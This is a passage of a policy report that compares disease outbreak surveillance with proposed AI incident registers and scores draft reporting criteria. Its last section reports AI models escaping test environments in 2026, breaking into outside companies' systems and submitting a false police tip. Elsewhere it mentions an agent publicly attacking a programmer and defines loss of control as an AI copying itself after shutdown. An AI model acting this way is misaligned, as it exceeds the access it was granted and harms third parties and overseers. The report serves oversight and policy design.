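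These fears are reasonable. In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa detected a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, with unusually many mutations. They shared its genetic sequence, and South Africa announced the discovery. *Omicron* reports that the United Kingdom was the first to ban flights from the region and that other countries followed. According to *The End of the Beginning?*, the bans did severe economic damage, especially to tourism. Patients in southern Africa were also often the last to receive vaccines adapted to Omicron, although the region's early warning had helped make those vaccines possible.

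The travel bans did not keep Omicron out. It was already dominant in the United Kingdom by 15 December, the day the government lifted its ban. *Travel restrictions and variants of concern* (Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2022) points out that some governments also banned travel from neighbouring countries, despite evidence that the variant had spread far beyond the region.

International law, through the International Health Regulations, allows travel restrictions only if they rest on scientific principles and are no more restrictive than reasonably available alternatives. Meier and colleagues accept that restrictions slowed the arrival of COVID-19 in some places, so a short ban can be defensible while a government prepares. A ban aimed only at the countries that reported first is much harder to defend, because the virus may be just as common in countries that haven't looked for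 it.

Before the 2005 rules, WHO expected its advice to protect countries that reported promptly. It also warned that if the system could not limit losses in trade and tourism, governments were "likely to ignore the obligation to notify and report". When Omicron emerged, governments imposed travel bans without regard to WHO's guidance, and WHO had no practical way to stop them under the regulations.

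Another approach is to reward reporting. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* finds evidence from bacterial meningitis that incentives affect whether countries report, and suggests subsidising vaccines for those that do. But compensating a country for a lost tourist season would be expensive, and governments would have to agree on the payment before the outbreak.

### Searching for outbreaks without waiting for reports

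Because it is hard to keep honest reporting from harming those who report, health agencies also try to make concealment less effective. They search news and rumours for signs of outbreaks, a practice called event-based surveillance, which can start without a disease list or a cooperative government.

Grein and colleagues describe how a report moved through the network WHO had run since 1997. A Canadian program, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, continuously searched about 600 sources, including news agencies and medical journals. Other reports came from aid organisations and from email groups such as ProMED, which anyone could subscribe to. ProMED's subscribers send in news of outbreaks, and specialist moderators check and comment on it before sending it out.

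The WHO team then judged each event by criteria similar to those in the later two-of-four test. If an event seemed important enough, WHO's regional offices asked the country's health authorities to confirm the details. Meanwhile, the team described it in a confidential weekly email to about 800 health professionals. The team publicly reported only outbreaks that the government had officially confirmed.

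Of the 246 outbreaks in the first two years, 71% first reached WHO through unofficial sources. These sources supplied most of the first reports even for the three notifiable diseases. The team also checked 69 events that it left off its weekly list. Of all 315 events, only six proved unfounded, including two rumours of smallpox. The number is low partly because the team had already discarded most of what it received.

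The system did less well on speed. Among outbreaks with a known start date, the median delay before WHO heard of them was 18 days, and official and unofficial sources took about equally long. For acute respiratory illness the median was more than 50 days, perhaps because the early cases look like ordinary winter infections. Event-based surveillance found more outbreaks, but it could find them only after someone local had noticed a problem.

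WHO counted 538 outbreaks in 132 countries from January 1998 to March 2002. Some reports were false, and false reports can be expensive. WHO's *Global health security* (2001) describes two cases in which unverified information on websites caused countries severe financial losses. This was one reason WHO checked reports privately with governments first.

Media searches also miss some outbreaks. The team heard less from places with few internet connections and from media in languages that the search software handled badly. Only six of the 246 outbreaks were in industrialised countries, mainly because WHO assumed that these countries could manage their own outbreaks. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* finds shorter reporting delays in countries with wider internet access and a freer press. A government that controls its newspapers can therefore weaken this surveillance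 too.

### What the power to publish changed

The old rules left WHO dependent on the affected government. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) reports that on 27 November 2002 the Canadian network alerted WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China, but the Chinese government dismissed WHO's request for more information. The 2005 regulations allow WHO to act on unofficial reports. If a government refuses to cooperate, WHO can share what it knows with other countries when the risk is serious enough.

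Ge uses a mathematical model to explain why this might change governments' behaviour. A government with a severe outbreak decides whether to report it, and other countries then choose how much aid to send and how strict a travel or trade ban to impose. Once they are sure that the outbreak is severe, their choices are:

- aid = (1 + *α*) / *γ*
- ban = (1 − *α*) / *λ*

Here *α* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the affected country is tied to the others, *γ* is the cost of aid, and *λ* is the cost of a ban. A well-connected country, with *α* near 1, can expect plenty of aid and almost no ban, so it reports voluntarily. An isolated country can expect less aid and a heavy ban, so it hides the outbreak if it can. But if WHO will publish the news anyway, hiding the outbreak doesn't prevent the ban and the government loses some credibility, so the isolated country reports too.

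To test this, Ge counted the notices about each of 151 countries in WHO's public bulletin, Disease Outbreak News, from 1996 to 2019. Ge measured a country's isolation by how far its votes at the United Nations differed from those of the United States. After 2005, the number of notices about isolated countries rose relative to the number about other countries. Isolation from China or Russia had no such effect.

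The result supports the model, but not conclusively. The estimated effect is more than four times as large when the analysis allows for each country's own trend over time, so its size is very uncertain. The number of notices could also have risen because WHO became bolder rather than because governments became more honest. Ge therefore repeated the analysis using only the notices that showed some sign of government cooperation, and the result held. But a government that cooperates after WHO asks about an outbreak might not have volunteered the information.

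SARS may have changed governments' behaviour before the new rules did. According to *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*, the delay between ProMED's reports and WHO's fell sharply in 2003, four years before the rules took effect. By then governments could see that news of an outbreak would probably get out.

Governments do not always answer WHO's questions on time. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* covers the Western Pacific from September 2006 to January 2017. WHO's regional office asked governments to verify 13 events it had heard about from other sources, and found evidence of a reply within 24 hours for eight.

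In Ge's model, the power to publish also raises a fairness problem. It gives everyone better information but leaves isolated countries worse off, because they now face strict bans with little aid. An AI authority that could publish incidents without a company's consent might similarly harm companies with few allies in government or industry. The threat of publication would work only if the authority could find incidents for itself.

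More recent totals are hard to interpret. *Global distribution and health impact of infectious disease outbreaks, 1996–2023* counts 3,013 outbreak events in WHO's reports over 28 years, or about 108 a year. It attributes 342 of them to Ebola, many times the number of separate Ebola outbreaks, so the total must include repeated updates on the same outbreak. The bulletin also leaves out some important events. It covered the Alpha and Beta variants but not Omicron, according to *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic*.

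### Sample sites, travellers and sewage

Some methods don't depend on anyone reporting an outbreak. Selected clinics, often called *sentinel sites*, test or count patients in the same way every week. Because the clinics and their methods stay the same, a rise in their figures is more likely to reflect a real increase in disease than a rise in voluntary reports, which news coverage may prompt. But a few clinics can easily miss a rare disease or a local outbreak.

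Travellers who return home ill can reveal diseases in countries with few laboratories. *Using European travellers as an early alert to detect emerging pathogens* looked at Europeans who came home with a severe form of *Shigella* dysentery. Their infections showed that the disease was in several African countries, including Mauritania in 1992 and Mali in 1993. Outbreaks in Africa took a median of two years to appear in a scientific journal. This method works only for places people visit and infections they catch there, which may not be the infections that most affect residents.

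Wastewater monitoring comes closest to closing the gap in the *Shigella* figures, because infected people shed many viruses and bacteria whether or not they see a doctor. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found vaccine-derived poliovirus in London's sewage, although no doctor had reported a paralysed patient. Health officials responded by offering children in the city an extra dose of vaccine. But a sewage sample can't identify who is infected, and a laboratory will usually find only the germs it tests for, so those who run the monitoring still need a list of germs to look for.

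## What a list would miss among AI incidents

An AI register would miss incidents that are unlisted, unrecognised or concealed, much as a disease list misses cases. AI can also harm millions of people slightly without producing anything an official could count as a case. Few researchers have measured these gaps. The best evidence comes from a trial that applied reporting criteria to ten incidents and a comparison of press reports with compulsory reports.

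### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues began with 27 features that existing rules use to judge incidents, in AI and in other fields. They reduced these to eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

1. Did AI contribute to the event?
2. Does an existing legal exemption, such as one for military use, exclude it?
3. Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone extract a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
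4. Does the event share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)?
6. Does containing the event require several countries to work together?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

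An event escalates to an international response if it meets the third criterion, or if it causes at least severe harm and spreads across borders. An alert leads to a lesser response, such as sharing information, and the assessor discards everything else.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
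| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate | Severe harm as a group |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert | Near miss |
| ChatGPT users showed signs of serious mental illness, with reports of deaths | Escalate | Severe harm as a group |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | A warning sign without severe harm |
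| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exemption |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate | A pattern of lasting, cross-border harm |
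| A linked network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | A pattern of lasting, cross-border harm |

Five incidents therefore escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded. It is unclear which part of the third criterion covered the espionage, since the hackers neither built a weapon of mass destruction nor stole a model. Perhaps the assessors counted misuse as a loss of control.

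The ricin result shows the danger of asking about AI's role first. If a chatbot had helped the plotters, the case would have met the third criterion and been escalated at once, but the assessment stopped because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Health agencies avoid this problem by accepting reports of suspected cases. An AI register could do the same for its most dangerous entries.

The decisions to escalate the Grok and ChatGPT incidents depended on judgement. Neither incident reached level 4 in any single category of harm, because the severity scale does not suitably describe distress or lost dignity. Gomez and colleagues still escalated both after grouping the individual cases. Their scale has no rule for adding up several level 3 harms, so another assessor could have followed the same criteria and escalated neither.

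Gomez and colleagues left novelty out of the eight criteria because they thought it was not enough by itself to justify escalation. No criterion in Annex 2 is enough by itself either, yet "unusual or unexpected" is one of its four. That criterion helped make the Wuhan cluster notifiable when the cause was still unknown. Without a similar one, the people running an AI register could be slower to notice a new kind of incident.

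Ten incidents are too few to represent every kind of AI harm, and two of them overlap because they draw on the same entry in the AI Incident Database. Gomez and colleagues both designed the criteria and applied them to the incidents, and they accept that other assessors might have decided differently. Most of the incidents were serious, so the exercise can't show how many false alarms the criteria would produce. The studies of Annex 2 were stricter because separate experts supplied the correct answers.

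### Faults in the current rules

Gomez and colleagues found four faults in the EU and Californian rules through this exercise. One is that the rules require harm to have already occurred, even for events such as the theft of model weights. (They quote SB 53's whistleblower definition, but the reporting rule has the same fault.) Gomez and colleagues would drop this requirement when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer might see its model help someone with a chemical weapon but not see what that person did next.

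A harm requirement also excludes most of the events people could learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses.

Another fault is that the rules assess each incident separately. Gomez and colleagues suggest that one fake nude image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while millions of them would rate 4 or 5. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures in finance, requires firms to assess incidents with the same root cause together.

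Some thresholds are also hard to apply. Before a developer can report a breach of fundamental rights, somebody has to list the relevant legal obligations, decide what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in the developer's data. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage are clear but very high, so a cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both. The EU's finance rules use several lower thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses.

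The remaining fault is that the rules cover only separate events. They exclude *standing conditions*, which are continuing harms spread over many people, with no clear start or single event to report.

### Harm without a case

Gomez and colleagues' main example of a standing condition is psychological harm from chatbots. They report that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It gives a separate estimate of 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent, which would be more than a million people in the same user base. Some users are in both groups.

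These figures measure distress among users, not how much of it ChatGPT caused. Some of these people would have been ill anyway, and the chatbot may have helped others. A health agency would have the same difficulty if it knew how many people in a town had a cough but not how many had caught the local virus.

The Grok images are a different kind of problem because they had a fairly clear start. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Gomez and colleagues give a peak of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) attributes this figure to Genevieve Oh, a researcher who analysed 24 hours of Grok's posts, so it is an average for one day. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that the five other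 leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour that day.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports a higher estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group sampled 20,000 of Grok's 4.6 million images and classed 65% as sexualised, which implies a total of about three million. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives the period as 29 December to 9 January, so Grok produced an average of more than 10,000 sexualised images an hour, well above the supposed peak. Either other days were much worse than the one Oh studied or the two counts defined a sexualised image differently.

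The OECD's monitor recorded all three million images as one incident. That is reasonable if an incident is defined as a failure of one product, but anyone counting incidents would give the episode the same weight as a single fake image.

### Reporting a change in the rate

A rule that required a report whenever an ongoing harm was present would always be triggered. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting abnormal changes in the harm instead. Banks do this with fraud, which they can never eliminate. They track their losses against a normal level, called a *baseline*, and escalate if the losses exceed a set tolerance. Health agencies treat seasonal influenza similarly.

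For chatbots, regulators would first have to agree on categories of harm. Developers would then measure each category continuously, and regulators would set reporting thresholds. For example, if the baseline were seven users in 10,000 a week, a developer might have to report whenever the figure stayed above nine for a month.

This remedy treats the existing level of harm as normal. A chatbot that had harmed the same large number of people every week since its release would never depart from its baseline. A fixed ceiling would help, and Gomez and colleagues include threshold crossings among their possible triggers. But somebody would have to decide how much harm is acceptable, a decision disease agencies rarely have to make so openly.

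No usable baseline exists yet, partly because developers measure different things. OpenAI looks for signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has studied "disempowerment potential", which only partly overlaps. According to Gomez and colleagues, Anthropic found severe disempowerment potential in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, out of 1.5 million, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Both companies published one-off studies, not continuous figures. If each developer chose its own baseline, regulators couldn't compare them.

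Rare events are also hard to measure consistently. OpenAI warns that small changes in method can noticeably change its estimates and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania and the software wrongly flags another 0.02%, for a total of 0.07%. If an update doubled the false alarms, the total would rise by more than a quarter, to 0.09%, even if the true rate stayed at 0.05%.

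Outsiders can sometimes track a rate themselves. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of the Grok images it sampled on X around the new year showed people in minimal clothing. The share was below 10% by mid-January, after X had restricted the feature. But Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images, which a sample of public posts on X would miss. Outsiders have no equivalent sample of private conversations with a chatbot.

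### Press reports compared with compulsory reports

Abraham and colleagues tested the reliability of press-based counts on self-driving cars because California provides an independent record. Companies that test these cars on the state's roads must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between July 2014 and February 2025, with the state's record from January 2019.

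The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). The database's mean reporting delay of 170 days doesn't seem to be the main reason, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction never produced a statistically significant correlation.

Abraham and colleagues then used each source separately to sort the months into their six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The sources agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the sources achieved:

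kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The press record therefore revealed almost nothing about the phase that the compulsory reports indicated.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the database. It had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in a phase that the state's record never entered, so the two sources could not agree on them. They agreed in about a third of the other months. The database also covered Teslas that a driver was supervising and some incidents outside California. The paper counts 85 months in a period that spans only 74, so the exact kappa may be wrong. But the weak correlation also suggests poor agreement, and the press record did not show three of the five shifts in the state's collision counts.

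Expert judgment did better than the statistics. Abraham and colleagues set aside the state's data, excluded Teslas, and used their knowledge of the industry to interpret the press reports. They picked out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. By their account, this identified two of the most important shifts. But they had already seen the state's figures, and the events mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe each car was. It would be a stronger test to have the press reports read by a panel that had never seen the compulsory reports.

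An AI authority could reasonably use experts to interpret press reports, but it shouldn't expect their interpretations to replace a compulsory count. It would also need a measure of use, such as mileage. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of press-reported incidents was flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, though the fall could have been due to chance.

### Who can see an AI incident

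A doctor with a measles patient can usually see the illness and order a test for its cause. With AI incidents, the people who know about the harm are often not the ones who know its cause. Gomez and colleagues call this *detection asymmetry*.

| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Misuse, near misses and the model's actions | Harm that happens later, outside its systems |
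| Business that uses the model | Failures in its own product | The same failure in other companies' products |
| Victim | The harm | Whether AI was involved, or which model |
| Hospital or police | Injuries or crimes, sometimes with a pattern | The full record of what the AI did |
| Journalist or researcher | Public outputs and victims' accounts | Private conversations and internal logs |

Hospitals can notice patterns that a developer would miss. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved people having their first episode of psychosis. A chatbot company wouldn't normally have those diagnoses, and the hospital couldn't know how many other users had similar conversations without falling ill. A register would need reports from both and a lawful way to link them without revealing the patient's identity.

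Developers also miss harm visible in their own data if they aren't looking for it. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators once searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company did not see how common disturbing conversations were. Developers that do look for such conversations still need staff to follow up. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the messages it has to review.

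Automated monitoring misses many technical failures too. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers Microsoft's services from June 2020 to February 2024. People, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in the generative AI services, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Users often found the cases in which the service ran normally but the model's answer was useless or inappropriate.

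These were mostly service failures, such as slow responses, rather than injuries. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and their monitors may well have improved since. But a monitor that checks response times isn't designed to detect a fluent, harmful answer, so a register would still need reports from users. Wei and Heim point out that some developers have no channel for users to report harm.

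Even good data from every developer would miss some incidents. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns in Gomez and colleagues' sample by looking at what appeared online. Public databases, on the other hand, usually lack sensitive records, such as an agent's written reasoning, that could show why it acted as it did, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*.

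For some AI harms, no company is in a position to report. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents rose to a persistently higher level in March 2022, after allowing for media attention and the spread of the tools. By then people had copied the software thousands of times, and its users were often anonymous. Requiring developers to report would do little here, so an authority would have to rely on reports from victims, the police and the platforms where the fakes appear.

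### Why a developer might stay silent

A company that reports an incident may face fines, lawsuits, bad publicity and questions from customers. It may also reveal something useful to competitors. If nobody else knows about the incident, silence costs nothing unless the truth comes out later. In simplified form, a company acting only in its own interest would report if:

cost of reporting < chance of exposure × cost of being caught hiding it

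Suppose reporting would cost a company $10 million, and being caught hiding the incident would cost it $40 million. The company would report only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 25%. For a break-in at another company, the chance of exposure is high because the victim has its own logs. For a near miss inside the developer's own laboratory, it may be close to zero unless an employee speaks up.

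This may partly explain why OpenAI was fairly open about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own investigation the following month, on the same day two outside firms published theirs, though it left some matters undisclosed. But companies also consider their reputation for honesty. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes further disclosures, including some incidents that outsiders might otherwise never have learned about.

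A company can also avoid reporting by reading the rules narrowly. Wei and Heim describe how some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws. Companies then did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would leave an AI authority without the logs it needs to confirm a case.

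### Protection for those who report

American aviation has the best-known solution. Since 1975, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports. NASA runs the system instead of the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim credit these protections, and the industry's part in designing the system, for much of its success.

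American railways copied the arrangement, also with NASA as administrator, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Protection evidently isn't enough if companies see no benefit in taking part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines have, since the developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions also help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

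AI law offers narrower protection. A report to the Commission can still lead to an investigation, and California withholds reports from the public, but the state can still see them. SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act.

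Whistleblower laws make hidden incidents more likely to come out, without excusing the company. Aviation's protection works mainly by making it safer for individuals to report. Offering a company the same terms would be a much larger concession, because the company decides how much to spend on safety. If a report guaranteed immunity, a developer could release a model it knew to be dangerous and protect itself by reporting each accident promptly.

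The threat of punishment can also make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite evidence that compulsory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies improved their security. But they also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports, though it measured intentions rather than behaviour. Shielding AI reports from the courts could also harm victims more than it does in medicine, because a patient has medical records, whereas the developer may hold the only evidence of what its model did.

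The case for protection is strongest for near misses, since nobody has been harmed and outsiders would seldom learn of them otherwise. According to Wei and Heim, researchers generally agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. An AI developer, however, often can't know whether an event was a near miss. It might report a theft of model weights as a near miss, and a criminal might use the weights in an attack a month later.

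A workable compromise would be to protect the report but not the conduct it describes. Regulators and courts couldn't use a near-miss report as evidence against the company, but they could still demand its logs and punish negligence proved from other sources. If a company promptly reported actual harm, an authority could reduce its fine without waiving it. Employees who report an event would need protection even if their employer had decided it wasn't reportable, because they may be reporting that decision.

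## A draft register, scored and tried on real incidents

The register described here is a worked example that no authority has adopted. It combines the parts of disease lists most likely to suit AI, and its numbers are placeholders. It can still be tried on real events. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during tests at several developers, and Anthropic published enough dates to compare with a reporting deadline.

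### The parts of the register

| Part | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | A short list of events that matter even if they harm nobody | 24 hours after somebody has good reason to suspect one |
| Tier 2 | A longer list of events that always go through a test | Seven days after discovery, if the event passes |
| Open test | Any other event, using the same test | Seven days after discovery, if the event passes |
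| Periodic counts | Standing conditions, such as distress among chatbot users | Every three months, with figures for total use |

The organisation that was running the AI system must report the event. Anyone else who learns of it through their work, such as a testing contractor, must report it unless someone already has. Washington State divides the duty among health care providers in much the same way. The register covers tests and unreleased models. A first report needs only basic facts: what happened, the model and version, whom it affected, when it happened and when the organisation found out. The seven-day deadline includes the time for assessment, so an organisation can't postpone it by assessing slowly.

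Each Tier 1 entry has a one-sentence case definition.

| Tier 1 entry | Case definition |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Somebody copies, without the developer's permission, the weights of a model that the developer has not released for download. |
| Break-in by an AI agent | An AI agent gets into a computer system without the owner's permission, and the people running the agent had not directed it at that system. |
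| Help with a weapon of mass destruction | Outside an authorised test, a model gives a user technical help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that the developer's safety rules forbid. |
| Loss of control | An AI system keeps running, or copies itself to another computer, after the people responsible for it have tried to shut it down. |

Three of these entries follow the immediate triggers that Gomez and colleagues proposed, and the break-in entry is new. The new entry excludes attacks in which criminals direct an agent at a target they chose, because those could easily be too common for a 24-hour tier. These attacks go in Tier 2, along with deaths linked to chatbots, services that produce sexualised images of real people, unauthorised use of a restricted model, disruption of critical infrastructure, and models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

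The test for Tier 2 and for unlisted events adapts the two-of-four test in Annex 2. An event is reportable if at least two answers are yes:

- Did anyone die or suffer serious injury, or did more than 1,000 people suffer a lesser harm?
- Did the system do something its developer had not intended, or is the cause unknown?
- Has the same failure happened elsewhere, or can the developer reproduce it?
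- Does anyone outside the organisation need to act to limit the damage?

The third question is whether an event has actually repeated, because almost any fault in a widely used model could spread. Events with the same cause go through the test as a group. Gomez and colleagues classify shared causes as technical, capability or contextual, with a different time window for each, and an authority could use the same scheme.

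The periodic counts would have to start as a trial, because developers don't yet measure the same harms.

### Scoring four candidates

The Australian scoring system can help decide what belongs on the list. Two of CDNA's twelve criteria, vaccine preventability and importance for Indigenous health, have no counterpart for AI. Without them the maximum falls from 48 points to 40, and the thresholds fall in proportion:

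- Recommend listing: 26 × 40/48 = 21.7, so 22 points or more.
- Consider further: 15 × 40/48 = 12.5, so 13 to 21 points.
- Do not list: 12 points or fewer.

The scores below are illustrative, and a real panel might well disagree with some of them.

| Criterion | Theft of weights | Break-in by an agent | Death linked to a chatbot | Sexualised deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for a response | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
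| Usefulness to prevention programmes | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| New or growing | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Potential to spread | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Severity of a single case | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Preventability | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Public or political concern | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| *Importance, subtotal* | *25* | *21* | *18* | *20* |
| A case is definable | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Completeness of data | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lack of other surveillance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
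| *Feasibility, subtotal* | *8* | *8* | *5* | *5* |
| **Total out of 40** | **33** | **29** | **23** | **25** |

Weight theft scores highest, mainly because a single case needs an immediate response and the thief can make unlimited copies. CDNA has no criterion for irreversible damage, which Gomez and colleagues treat as a separate reason to escalate. Adding that criterion would put weight theft further ahead.

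Break-ins get three points for preventability instead of four. Anthropic believes its own cases would not have happened if its tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, but OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

Deaths linked to chatbots get one point for spread because most conversations with a chatbot harm nobody, and CDNA gives one point to diseases that people seldom pass on, even to close contacts. Deepfakes get two for severity because CDNA scores the severity of an individual case, regardless of how many cases there are. Images of children would score higher because Gomez and colleagues suggest adjusting severity for the vulnerability of the people harmed. Four points instead of two would bring the total for such images to 27.

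All four candidates pass, but their total scores don't determine their tiers. A simple rule would be to put an entry in Tier 1 only if it scores four points on both "need for a response" and "a case is definable". Under that rule, stolen weights and break-ins go in Tier 1, and the other two go in Tier 2.

The result for chatbot deaths depends on the definability score, which people would certainly dispute. The entry gets two points for definability only if the panel accepts a definition such as "a person dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged them to". CDNA gives no points if a case is difficult to define, or if "agreement between stakeholders on definition cannot be reached". Bereaved families and AI companies could easily disagree about what counts as encouragement. The total would then fall from 23 to 21, and the panel would only consider the entry further.

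Read literally, CDNA's wording would let a company help keep an entry off the list by refusing to agree on a definition. An AI authority should instead score whether trained assessors, working separately, apply the definition the same way. An entry that scores zero on this should not be listed.

The rescaled thresholds are also open to dispute. New diseases may score nothing on the two missing criteria, as Andes virus did in the earlier example, so dropping both and lowering the thresholds makes listing easier. If the top threshold had stayed at 26, only stolen weights and break-ins would have passed. An authority could set better thresholds by first scoring a few dozen incidents that almost everyone agrees should or should not be on the list.

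### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face. On 23 July Anthropic began searching 141,006 records of its own tests, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

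The most serious of the three break-ins exposed a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, harmful software that Claude had put online ran on 15 outside systems. In the third, the model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic notified its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed.

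Other organisations had similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counts Meta's case as the third disclosure of this kind in a few weeks. Meta attributed the breach to a testing partner's error that gave the model unintended internet access, according to CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google also confirmed a case, which The Indian Express reported in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

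The false police tip was a different kind of event. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The submission was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic notified them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the event.

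| Event | Happened | Found | Made public | Part of the draft | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three break-ins | April 2026 or later | 24 July | 30 July | Tier 1 | 25 July |
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | 9 September | Tier 1 | One day after discovery |
| UK government test | By 4 August | By 4 August | 4 August | Tier 1 for any run that entered a system, otherwise the open test | One or seven days after discovery |
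| Meta break-in | By 5 August | By 5 August | 5 August | Tier 1 | One day after discovery |
| Google break-ins | By September | By September | September | Tier 1 | One day after discovery |
| False tip to police | 18 July | By 7 October | 9 October | Open test | Seven days after discovery |

The false tip isn't a break-in, because anyone may fill in a public form. It passes the open test on two questions, because Anthropic had not intended the submission and the same failure happened on another government website, where Claude also submitted forms. Nobody suffered serious harm, and the spam filter had already dealt with the tip.

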